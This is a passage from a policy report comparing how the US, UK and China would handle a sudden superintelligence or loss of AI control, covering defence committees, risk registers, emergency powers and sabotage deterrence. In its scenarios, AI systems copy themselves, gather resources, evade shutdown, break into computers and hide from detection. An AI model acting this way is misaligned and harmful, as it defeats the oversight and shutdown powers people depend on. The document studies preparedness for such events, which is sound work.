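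Section 1535 of the law, as reproduced by AGORA, requires the committee to form a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems", including any that approach or achieve AGI. The policy must cover how the department would evaluate, adopt and govern such systems and reduce their risks. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and develop ways to defend against their use of it. It must also study how people could override an advanced system through technical or operational controls.

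These duties cover a rival's breakthrough reasonably well. They also cover an AGI that the department itself uses, but they do not mention a system that nobody controls. They address an American company's breakthrough only as something the department might adopt. The law requires policies, forecasts and strategies, so the committee could comply without deciding who would lead in a crisis or what would trigger action. The law also does not define AGI, as the legal publication Lawfare notes, so people could disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

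The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee. Its other members include the deputy heads of the armed services, the under secretaries for research, acquisition and intelligence, the chief financial officer and the head of the AI office. These officials are senior enough to have a contingency plan written. They all work in the Defense Department, so the CIA, the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence are not represented.

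It is unclear whether the committee exists. The department had to create it by 1 April 2026. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material by 30 June showing that it had been formed or had met, and none appears to have been published since. They caution that this need not be a bad sign, because the law does not require the department to announce either step. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days on the plans for the committee. He wanted it to study China's AI security practices and what sabotage of frontier models might look like, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026).

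Even if the committee has met, it may not have done much. The law gives it no staff or budget of its own and requires only one meeting every three months. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it might meet just three or four times before reporting, and they worry that its busy members will delegate the work to people with less authority. The deputy secretary must send Congress an unclassified report by 31 January 2027 and publish it, although a classified annex may accompany it. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

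The draft defence bills for fiscal 2027 focus on nearer-term problems. Basumallik's team, in their review of the House and Senate versions, describe provisions on autonomous weapons, AI agents, and the reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, but no successor to the committee. The Senate version would also authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Of these proposals, incident reporting would help most in the scenario, because senior officials would hear sooner if one of the military's own systems began to misbehave. The final law may differ from both drafts.

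### What became of the 2024 memorandum

President Joe Biden's main directive on AI and national security, a memorandum issued in October 2024, included a small part of a response plan. It made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the government's main contact for companies willing to have frontier models tested. If an agency judged that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would give the developer the findings and recommend safeguards, but it could not make the developer do anything.

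On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced the Biden memorandum with the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a decisive shift from putting careful governance first to putting rapid adoption first. The new text largely supports that reading, as it directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay". If a company's next model were far more capable than expected, military networks could be among the first to run it.

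Several other measures in NSPM-11 would be useful in a crisis. The Director of National Intelligence must prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, which the government would need in order to check reports of a rival's breakthrough. The memorandum orders work on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts whom agencies could call on. The Pentagon and intelligence agencies must partner with willing companies to protect advanced AI. These partnerships may include help with securing data centres and vetting staff. Agencies must also prioritise research on keeping AI controllable.

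One of the memorandum's rules could make a loss of control harder to handle. It requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable or substantially alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The aim is understandable, since a commander does not want a company to switch off software during a battle, and the Pentagon had clashed with the AI company Anthropic over contract terms in February. But if a model began acting against its users, its developer might be the first to notice and would know best how to stop it. The developer would first have to reach an official with the authority to approve a shutdown, and the published text does not say who that is.

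The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again. The definition covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from faults, data leaks and attacks that degrade an AI system. The term might be left over from an earlier draft, or it might matter in the classified annex that NSPM-11 also ordered. Either way, the definition concerns systems that perform worse than they should, so it does not fit a runaway superintelligence, which would be highly capable.

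### The AI strategy and the directive on autonomous weapons

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 is a plan for adoption. It calls for an "AI first" fighting force and sets deadlines for developing new tools, according to a summary in the Government Accountability Office report *Artificial Intelligence*. The strategy also tells the department to choose models free of company rules that would limit lawful military uses. Basumallik's team quote its claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. Accepting imperfect alignment for the sake of speed may be sensible for software that sorts satellite images, but it would be much more dangerous for a system that could resist correction.

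Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials normally review such a weapon before formal development and again before its first use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Under the 2026 defence law, the department must tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days.

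The directive does address one type of lost control: a weapon attacking something its operators did not intend. It calls for designs that reduce the chance of such failures and limit their consequences, which would help with a drone that strayed from its target area. But the directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to an AI system that broke into computers, the most plausible first step for a runaway model. Its reviews depend on whether a system is a weapon that chooses its own targets, not on how intelligent the system is.

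NSPM-11 ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year afterwards to keep pace with AI. No updated version appears to have been published. Annual reviews are better than the ten-year gap before the last revision, but would still be too slow for a change that took weeks.

The 2026 law also requires a common method for assessing the AI models the department uses, but the method is not due until June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems are not due until January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in research or testing do not count. Basumallik and colleagues point out that this definition could leave out some of the most powerful systems. A sudden leap in capability would probably show up first in an experimental model with a few dozen users.

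On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, he said "superintelligence", cheap computing and cheap manufacturing had spread low-cost precision weapons. He meant technology that armies already use in Ukraine. The new command might eventually write contingency plans, but nothing published makes it, or any existing command, responsible for handling the arrival of a superintelligence.

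### What the auditors found

The GAO report, published on 14 October 2026, examined how well the department follows its own principles for "responsible AI". These date from 2020, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 tasks. The auditors reviewed the department's guidance, interviewed officials and surveyed ten parts of the department about ten AI projects, including tools for recognising targets. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, so the ten selected projects cannot represent them all.

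The Responsible AI Division, which was in charge of this work, was small and getting little help. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The division belongs to the Pentagon's AI office, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name but the same mission, according to Military AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reported that 29 of the 64 pieces of work were still unfinished in April. A council where different parts of the department could discuss shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division was busy with other work.

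KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most survey respondents had taken at least first steps towards following the principles, but four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with them. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use. That may be less worrying than it sounds because some of the projects were at an early stage, but continuous monitoring is how the military would notice that a system had begun doing something it should not.

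GAO recommended that the department write a charter for the council that sets out its duties and how often it meets, and that it deal with the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. GAO also suggested that Congress order the department to carry out two older recommendations. One is to state which organisations are responsible for which AI work. The other, from GAO's earlier review of the AI workforce, is to put someone in charge of identifying that workforce and set a timeline.

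The auditors' findings are mainly evidence about the department's capacity to respond to an AI emergency. Commanders would need people who could judge whether a strange report reflected a software fault, an enemy attack or a model acting on its own. The department had trouble keeping ten such posts filled when there was no emergency, and it still has no complete list of the AI specialists it employs elsewhere. The auditors did not ask about superintelligence, and a fully staffed Responsible AI Division would not amount to a plan for one.

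### The argument over speed

Senior officials defend the emphasis on speed as a way to stay ahead of China. On 23 September, after several heads of AI companies called for slower development, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He accepted that the technology carries risks but argued that the United States should use its lead, MeriTalk reported. Hegseth told senators that AI helps forces find targets and respond faster than an adversary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

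This is a strong argument about ordinary military AI. An army that can analyse drone footage in minutes has an advantage over one that needs hours, and China would not stop adopting military AI just because the United States did. Rapid adoption might also help if superintelligence arrived suddenly. By September, up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for frontier models, and people who use these tools every day may be quicker to spot odd behaviour. But they would also depend on the tools more, and a misbehaving model would have access to more systems.

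In a letter of 21 September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons expressed concern that agencies had put adoption and experimentation ahead of "effective governance". The Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, citing Politico, reported that Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that a runaway AI could damage the Pentagon's systems as easily as any other organisation's, and that the department had avoided assessing this risk. In a survey covered by DiMolfetta (2026) in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, dozens of current and former officials put the risk of people losing control of AI at 10% or higher. Nearly half of those surveyed had served in the Defense Department or still did.

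Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, agrees with much of the case for speed. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025), he said the Defense Department should adopt AI much faster and the country should tighten controls on exports to China. But he distinguishes the race with China for economic and military strength, which he wants the United States to win, from the race to build AGI or superintelligence, which he thinks no country can win while nobody knows how to control the result. He believes that treating them as a single race "invites catastrophe".

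The distinction weakens the argument that holding back would be "unilateral disarmament". A country could buy AI for logistics and surveillance as fast as possible while choosing not to build a system it could not control. But the same companies, chips and models serve both purposes, so a general slowdown in frontier AI development would eventually slow the military's tools as well. Beall proposes negotiating a "grand bargain" with China so that neither country has to hold back alone.

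Beall also lists the preparations he thinks are missing: classified tests for loss of control, early warning of foreign AGI programmes, and plans for responding to sudden jumps in capability. He wants contingency plans for attacks on American AI projects, including commando raids, missile strikes and the assassination of leading researchers. He also asks officials to consider nationalising AI development if it threatened the constitutional order. Since he spoke, NSPM-11 has made foreign AI an intelligence priority, and Executive Order 14409 has ordered classified tests, but for cyber skills rather than loss of control. The government has not published any of the contingency plans he asked for, if it has written any.

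### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state could respond to a rival that seemed close to superintelligence by sabotaging its project. This idea is the basis of a deterrence doctrine proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. The paper calls the doctrine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

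The paper argues that a country has reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project whether or not the rival could control the result. A rival that kept control might be able to dominate everyone else, and losing control would put everyone in danger. The country could probably stop the project, because training a frontier model requires large data centres that depend on outside power and cooling. A government that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing ahead. According to the paper, states are already in roughly this position, whether or not they admit it.

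The sabotage could start small. If Chinese spies learned that an American laboratory had handed most of its research to AI systems that were rapidly improving one another, China might first tamper secretly with a training run and spoil several weeks of work. If the laboratory carried on, hackers might attack its power supply. A missile strike on the data centre would be a last resort. In "Superintelligence Strategy", the hope is that both governments would understand these steps in advance and settle for slower projects that each could check. The paper also suggests building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

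Critics question whether a government would know when to act, which the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called an observability problem. Satellites can show a new data centre but not a better method for using existing chips. A government might miss a real breakthrough or attack over a false one. Supporters reply that large AI projects employ many people and are hard to hide from spies, and that even a moderate chance of discovery should discourage a race. They also propose a clear line, such as full automation of AI research. That would help, but laboratories hand over research to AI gradually, and two hostile governments could easily disagree about when one of them had crossed it.

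Sabotage also probably would not work for long. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. A trained model is easier to preserve than a centrifuge, because its owner can keep copies in several places. Supporters can answer that a delay of a few months might be enough for talks, and that the best time to attack is before training finishes. Governments that accept either argument would be under pressure to act early, when they have the least information.

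This pressure is where the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it attacks first, to prevent something that may never happen, and its target may have nuclear weapons. Beall fears that the prospect of a rival's permanent advantage will tempt states into preventive war, and he calls talk of bombing data centres irresponsible. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have defended deterrence as the best option available. The alternatives are unattractive, since nothing restrains an open race and a treaty needs inspections that neither side has yet accepted. But even if deterrence is better than an open race, it could still be likely to start a war.

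No public US document adopts MAIM, and official texts treat sabotage as something to defend against. The steering committee must find ways to counter adversaries' use of AI, and the same defence law has the NSA write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, as Lawfare explains. NSPM-11 promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which by MAIM's own logic is the ambition most likely to provoke an attack. The United States could be secretly preparing to sabotage foreign AI projects, but those preparations would deter China only if Washington told Beijing about them.

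## Britain's risk registers, capability tests and official scenarios

Britain has no published plan for a sudden superintelligence, although parts of its government have considered scenarios close to that. The science ministry keeps a register of risks that includes loss of control of an AI system, and government scientists have described a world in which AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. The national list of emergencies treats AI as a gradual pressure on the country. Britain publishes much of its method for compiling that list, so outsiders can see how a sudden superintelligence might be left off it.

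### How officials score a danger

British officials assess the most serious dangers in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publish an external version, the National Risk Register. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

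Each risk belongs to one department, whose officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they find plausible after leaving out highly unlikely extremes. They score its likelihood from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%), and its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including those to people, the economy and essential services. Panels of outside experts then challenge the result. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, or "disease X", scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and planners assume that up to half the population would fall ill.

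The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* explains that departments and local emergency planners use these assessments to write response plans and build the means to carry them out. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government also described internal operational plans for each catastrophic risk, which divide the work between the Cabinet Office and the lead department. A risk left out of the assessment would not normally get one of these plans.

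### Checking the reported rules

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the British system "by definition" excludes the hard-to-anticipate events AI may cause. They point to its two-year horizon, its minimum likelihood and its treatment of AI as a chronic risk. Government documents support only part of this argument.

The two-year horizon now applies only to malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, because hostile groups can change their methods quickly. Officials look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, so they could consider an AI company losing control of its own system at any time up to 2031. Some of the shorter forecasts for superintelligence fall within that period.

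The minimum likelihood, a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event in the next year, comes from guidance for officials that the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence. The guidance is old, since it refers to the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which the government split up in 2022. The 2026 guide mentions no such minimum, and its lowest band is anything below 0.2%. Officials may still apply the old minimum internally, but it is very low. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*, an article in the Australian policy journal The Strategist, put the chance of losing control of an AI system at 10–20% over five years, which would earn the same likelihood score as disease X. The old minimum would exclude this risk only if even the lower figure were about 2,000 times too high. The estimate covers systems well short of superintelligence, but the risk from a more powerful system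 would fall below the minimum only if it were far less likely.

The UK government currently classes AI as a chronic risk. The 2026 guide defines acute risks as "discrete, time bound events" that need a sudden emergency response. Chronic risks gradually erode the economy, security or way of life over many years, and the guide's examples are climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI. Officials assess chronic risks separately, in the government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 of them and has separate entries for AI, cyber threats and the dominance of large technology companies.

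### Proposing superintelligence as a risk

Suppose an official proposes adding a scenario to the national assessment in which a company loses control of a superintelligent system and has days to respond. This is clearly an acute risk by the guide's definition, but colleagues could object that AI is already listed as a chronic risk. The rules connect the two lists by requiring the owners of acute risks to show how chronic risks could make their emergencies worse. But this encourages owners to think of AI as something that helps an attacker. The guide's example is AI that automates cyberattacks, making them faster and easier to launch.

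The official would next need a likelihood. Under the older guidance, malicious risks could qualify without one if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to attack and that the country was vulnerable. A system that does not yet exist has neither intent nor capability, so the official would still need a probability, and experts disagree enormously about it. The guidance let officials put a proposal "under review" if there was not enough evidence to assess it, and a lack of evidence seems a likelier reason for rejection than the minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000.

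Officials would also find it difficult to write the worst case, because the guidance told them to base it on material such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. They have plenty of this for floods but none for superintelligence. A scenario in which a weaker model copies itself onto rented servers would be easier to justify, but the country would then prepare for a system that it could probably contain. The impact scale also stops at 5, so a national blackout and the permanent loss of human control over the country would get the same score.

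Finally, the older guidance discouraged entries whose consequences resembled those of a more likely risk. An official who described the scenario by its effects, such as failed power stations and payment systems, might hear that the list already covered them. Britain deliberately prepares for consequences that many emergencies share. This is sensible for generators and bottled water, which people need after any long blackout. It works less well for restoring power, because a superintelligence, unlike a storm, could watch engineers repair a line and then bring it down again.

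None of these rules forbids an entry on superintelligence. Disease X shows that officials will plan for something nobody has identified, although past pandemics give them a basis for estimating its likelihood. They could define a hypothetical AI system in the same way, by what it can do. Officials are also reviewing how to consider several scenarios for each risk and will start applying the lessons in 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), an implementation report on the plan of that name. A single entry on loss of control could then include both a small escape and a superintelligence.

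### A departmental register that includes loss of control

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the register already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which did include such scenarios. He did not promise that the next National Risk Register would include them.

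The July edition added seven risks, none of which is loss of control of AI. Defence Online (2026) reported that the additions included interference in the democratic process and several cyber threats, and linked the update to AI's role in making cyberattacks more sophisticated and widespread. The other additions include failures of digital systems, disruption to the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network.

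Jarvis's answer is good evidence that the science department has named part of the scenario. It gives no indication of what the department would do, because the AI register is not public.

The older guidance describes the national assessment as a selection from the departments' registers. If officials still work this way, they have probably had the chance to consider loss of control. They may have rejected it, put it under review, or included it only in the classified assessment, since the public register leaves out some highly sensitive subjects.

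### The test of 23 capabilities

The UK government published the Resilience Action Plan in July 2025 to strengthen the country against all kinds of emergency. The work includes the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal test of how well government could respond to the worst cases in its planning assumptions. The assessment comes closer to measuring preparedness than a risk register does.

In 2026 officials held sessions on all 23 of the government's response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team red-teamed the assessment, looking for weaknesses in the officials' conclusions. The Cabinet Office reported that departments were addressing the "systemic findings" but did not describe them.

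The government has not published the cases it used, so outsiders cannot tell whether any involved AI. If the planning assumptions come from the national assessment, as they have in the past, AI would have featured mainly as something that makes other emergencies worse. The Government Office for Science, which was producing its AI scenarios at about the same time, supported the red team. The red team could easily have asked how well a capability would cope with a runaway AI system, but nothing published shows that it did.

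Separate tests of local preparedness covered subjects including cyber incidents, telecoms failures and disruption to power and water. Like FEMA's plans in the United States, these preparations would help people cope with damage caused by an AI system but would not stop the system itself.

The government is also reviving its "War Books", manuals that set out what each department does as the country moves towards war. The revival is part of a Home Defence Programme that aligns military and civilian planning, and ministers intend to hold a national exercise on it. The manuals could be valuable if a rival state's breakthrough led to a military crisis, but they would be less useful against a system that nobody controlled.

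The implementation report has a short passage on AI, which covers jobs, social trust and deepfakes and includes a promise to "continue to explore the challenges". The passage comes under longer-term challenges, after a section on the year ahead that deals with heatwaves, El Niño and energy prices.

### Five worlds in 2030

Officials instead discuss very advanced AI in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which the Government Office for Science published on 15 June 2026. The office produced it with the AI Security Institute and the science department. It updates scenarios that officials and more than 70 experts began developing in 2023.

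In 2023 the team built its scenarios from five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. It removed those that contradicted themselves, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The 2026 version uses the same method with six uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, its security, how widely people use it, its effect on jobs, and cooperation between countries. The resulting scenarios differ sharply in how well people control AI.

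| World | What AI can do by 2030 | Security and control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Safeguards contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Safeguards struggle, and some systems escape control |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Dangerous incidents have led to much better safety |
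| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Systems generally behave, but serious misuse continues |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Misaligned systems pose severe risks |

Take-Off is the scenario closest to the arrival of superintelligence. AI progress accelerates rapidly, the economy grows, and many people lose their jobs. Developers give safety a lower priority because they are racing one another, and countries cooperate little. AI in this scenario outperforms experts at virtually everything, which falls slightly short of far exceeding them, but a government ready for it would already have made many of the preparations needed for superintelligence.

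Open Frontier may be more useful to emergency planners. In this scenario, AI progress has slowed, but operators still occasionally lose control of their systems. Some of these systems have coordinated vast numbers of copies, gathered resources and evaded shutdown. So even a department that considers Take-Off far-fetched has reason to work out how it would shut a system down.

The Government Office for Science suggests using the scenarios for contingency planning and early warning, and asks policy teams to work out what each one would mean for their own area. The scenarios are not themselves a plan, and every page of the PDF edition carries a notice that they are "not a statement of government policy". They leave out anything the British government might do, because departments are supposed to test their own policies against each scenario. They also give no likelihoods, so officials could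 not simply copy Take-Off into the national risk assessment.

This is a reasonable division of labour, since a health official knows better than a forecaster how a hospital would cope, but it depends on the departments doing their part. The office reports that departments used the 2023 set widely to test policies, but none has published a crisis plan based on Take-Off. Mengesha and colleagues complain that the exercise explores possible worlds without establishing what government must be able to do in them, though they accept that this may be a necessary first step. The scenarios concentrate on outcomes by 2030, so a department would still have to invent the events leading to them, including the first sign that something had gone wrong.

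### Who would lead, and what they could order

Britain normally puts one department in charge of an emergency, chosen for its everyday knowledge of the subject. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is the obvious candidate to lead the response to a sudden superintelligence. If the system attacked computers, the National Cyber Security Centre would provide much of the technical help. Ministers could meet in COBR, the government's crisis committee, with support from a COBR Directorate the Cabinet Office formed in 2025. The Cabinet Office has also strengthened its own leadership role in emergencies that affect the whole country at once.

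These arrangements would let ministers start work within hours, but senior officials and ministers could still be confused about who is responsible for what. A UK Parliament committee that examined the National Security Strategy found "a distinct lack of clarity" about which departments were responsible for which parts of national security. A runaway AI would involve several departments from the start. The science department knows the companies, the Home Office oversees the police, and the Foreign Office would have to contact the US government, because most of the leading developers are American.

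The AI Security Institute, part of the science department, would probably understand the system best. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test frontier models, often before release, and study how to make them safer. But it is not a regulator. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it has no legal power to demand a model, delay a release or order a shutdown. In a crisis it could tell ministers that a system was dangerous, but they would need some other legal authority to act.

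The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers the broadest authority. In an emergency, they can make temporary regulations with the force of law, including regulations that allow property to be taken or destroyed. This power could probably cover an order to disconnect a data centre. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or involve war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. Ministers can act when it is about to happen, but they must find that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. Regulations lapse within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them, though ministers can make new ones.

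This fits better than most of the American emergency powers because it does not depend on a foreign threat or a shortage of goods. If the runaway model from the American example had copied itself onto servers in Slough, ministers could act against the British data centre even though the developer was in California. But they would first have to believe that serious damage was likely, and they might know only that an unfamiliar program was running there. Lawyers would also have to draft the regulations quickly and with little experience to guide them, since ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government is now reviewing the act and has asked for views on it.

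Narrower powers might be quicker. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a notice requiring a telecommunications operator to take steps in the interests of national security, if a judicial commissioner approves. The act defines such operators broadly enough that some cloud companies may qualify. Recipients generally cannot reveal these notices, so the public might never know if officials had prepared to use the power against a runaway AI. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, contains a power to direct regulated businesses, including large data centres, over cyber threats to national security. Both powers mainly concern the companies that carry or host a system, so they might not cover its developer, which would know most about how to stop it.

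### A framework borrowed from biological security

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, has proposed filling these gaps with a preparedness framework for AI security incidents. *Preparing for AI emergencies*, a summary of the proposal by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes four objectives. The government would obtain information about threats from frontier AI. The government and companies would take proportionate steps to prevent known threats. They would also regularly test a response involving the whole of society, including the leading AI companies. During an acute incident, the government would have strong legal powers to make those companies act quickly.

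The Centre modelled this on Britain's approach to biological security, which is more developed. The government publishes a progress report on the 15 intended outcomes of its 2023 Biological Security Strategy, and says it is on track to meet the medium-term commitments by 2028. It has also held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. Britain has no comparable public programme for AI. A similar one would at least require someone to report each year on whether the country could detect and contain a runaway system.

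The comparison is weaker on the means of responding. Britain has public laboratories and a national health service, so officials can do much of the work against a disease themselves. For AI, they depend on a few companies, mostly abroad, for warning and expertise. This makes the Centre's proposal for legal powers more important, although a British order might be hard to enforce against an American developer, and easier against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Agreeing the powers in advance would also let Parliament set limits on them more carefully than it could during a crisis.

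The Centre wanted the government to put requirements for anticipating threats into a planned AI bill. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also called for a comprehensive AI law, but the government's AI update that month listed no bill on frontier AI.

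## Emergency plans and reporting laws in China, the European Union and elsewhere

China's national emergency plan mentions AI once, in a list of things for officials to monitor. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce that duty since 2 August 2026. Either system could alert officials to a runaway model within days. What they would do next is much less clear, because a duty to report incidents to the government doesn't set out how the government should respond.

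### China's emergency system

China built its present emergency system, which officials call "One Plan, Three Systems", after the SARS epidemic of 2003. The plan is a set of written plans, from the national one down to those of counties and companies. The three systems are the bodies in charge, the procedures that connect them, and the laws behind both. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) credits the arrangement with clear responsibilities and quick mobilisation of resources, and argues that it is a good foundation for handling AI.

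China's main emergency law is the Emergency Response Law of 2007, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2024) revised in June 2024. It covers sudden natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public order that require emergency measures and may seriously harm society. The law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. For an escaped AI system, the first phase might include deciding who can order a data centre to shut down, and the second might include watching cloud computers for copies of the system. Officials would cut off the copies in the third phase and work out how the system had escaped in the fourth.

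### AI in the national plan of 2025

In February 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the first new version of the national emergency plan in nearly 20 years (Peking University Institute of Urban Governance, 2025). The text printed in Zhengzhou Daily (2025) requires local governments and departments to monitor "AI security" along with earthquakes, infectious diseases, plant pests, road traffic and unusual movements in financial markets. The Chinese word for security also means safety, so the phrase could cover anything from the theft of a model to a model that is itself dangerous.

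Zhang and colleagues argue that AI's place on this list beside earthquakes and epidemics indicates that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. But the list also includes plant pests and traffic, so it is weak evidence of how large a disaster the drafters had in mind. AI is also missing from the plan's classification of emergencies. Better evidence of high-level interest comes from April 2025, when President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

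Officials could still fit many AI emergencies into the plan. It classes cybersecurity and data security incidents as accidents and has the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, coordinate the response. The regulator would take charge at first if a model broke into computers. In the gravest emergencies, the Central Committee and the State Council make the decisions, and they can form a national command that includes departments of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. The plan specifies who leads the response to a network attack more clearly than the American directive of 2016, which splits the work among three agencies.

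The conditions for starting a response are less clear. The national plan leaves them to special plans for each type of emergency. The special plan for cyber incidents, which the regulator published in 2017, covers harm to networks from human causes, hardware or software faults, and natural disasters. Officials could start the plan by calling a runaway model a software fault. But they would have no grounds to start it if a laboratory had quietly built a superintelligence and harmed no network. The American cyber plan has the same gap.

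Two provisions of China's national plan suit an unfamiliar, fast-moving emergency. Officials must immediately report anything that might grow into a major incident, even if it falls below the usual threshold. The plan also requires them to raise the response level decisively when they face an extreme event that was unlikely but is very dangerous. An official who heard that a model was copying itself would therefore have written authority to respond strongly, even if the response later proved excessive.

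The authorities also have strong powers inside China. They can requisition property as emergency supplies, and the Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, they cut off most of the region's internet for about ten months. Such a government would not hesitate long to disconnect a data centre, and no court is likely to stop it as the US Supreme Court stopped Truman. If a copy of the system were on servers in Virginia, Beijing would have to ask Washington for help, perhaps through the AI incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026.

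The plan's weak point is probably the flow of information to Beijing. Provincial officials normally lead the response even to the most serious emergencies, at least at first, and cities and counties handle smaller ones. The plan forbids officials to delay, falsify or conceal reports, which suggests its drafters expected some to try. After SARS, China gave hospitals an online system for reporting infectious diseases directly to the national level. But by most accounts, hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local officials in the first weeks of Covid-19, and those officials were slow to pass on bad news. Local leaders might similarly delay bad news to protect a prized AI company.

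The regulator has since tightened the deadlines for reporting cyber incidents. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report any incident above the lowest grade within one hour, and most other network operators must do so within four. These deadlines are far shorter than the American and European ones for AI incidents. But they start when the operator discovers the incident, and a model good at hacking might delay its discovery.

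The national plan also requires the bodies that write emergency plans to rehearse them regularly, and officials who fail to do so can be punished. The bodies choose which scenarios to rehearse. Another State Council plan, for modernising emergency response between 2026 and 2030, sets tasks aimed at workplace safety and disasters, according to Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026).

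### The safety framework and the emergency guide

Chinese officials have written about loss of control more directly in the AI Safety Governance Framework. Two bodies under the internet regulator publish it: TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. The first version, from September 2024, mostly listed risks and principles, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares it to a declaration. The most extreme risk in that version was an AI that became self-aware and escaped human control. The second version, from September 2025, has over 30 measures for the stages of a system's life, such as keeping the ability to return to an earlier version of a model.

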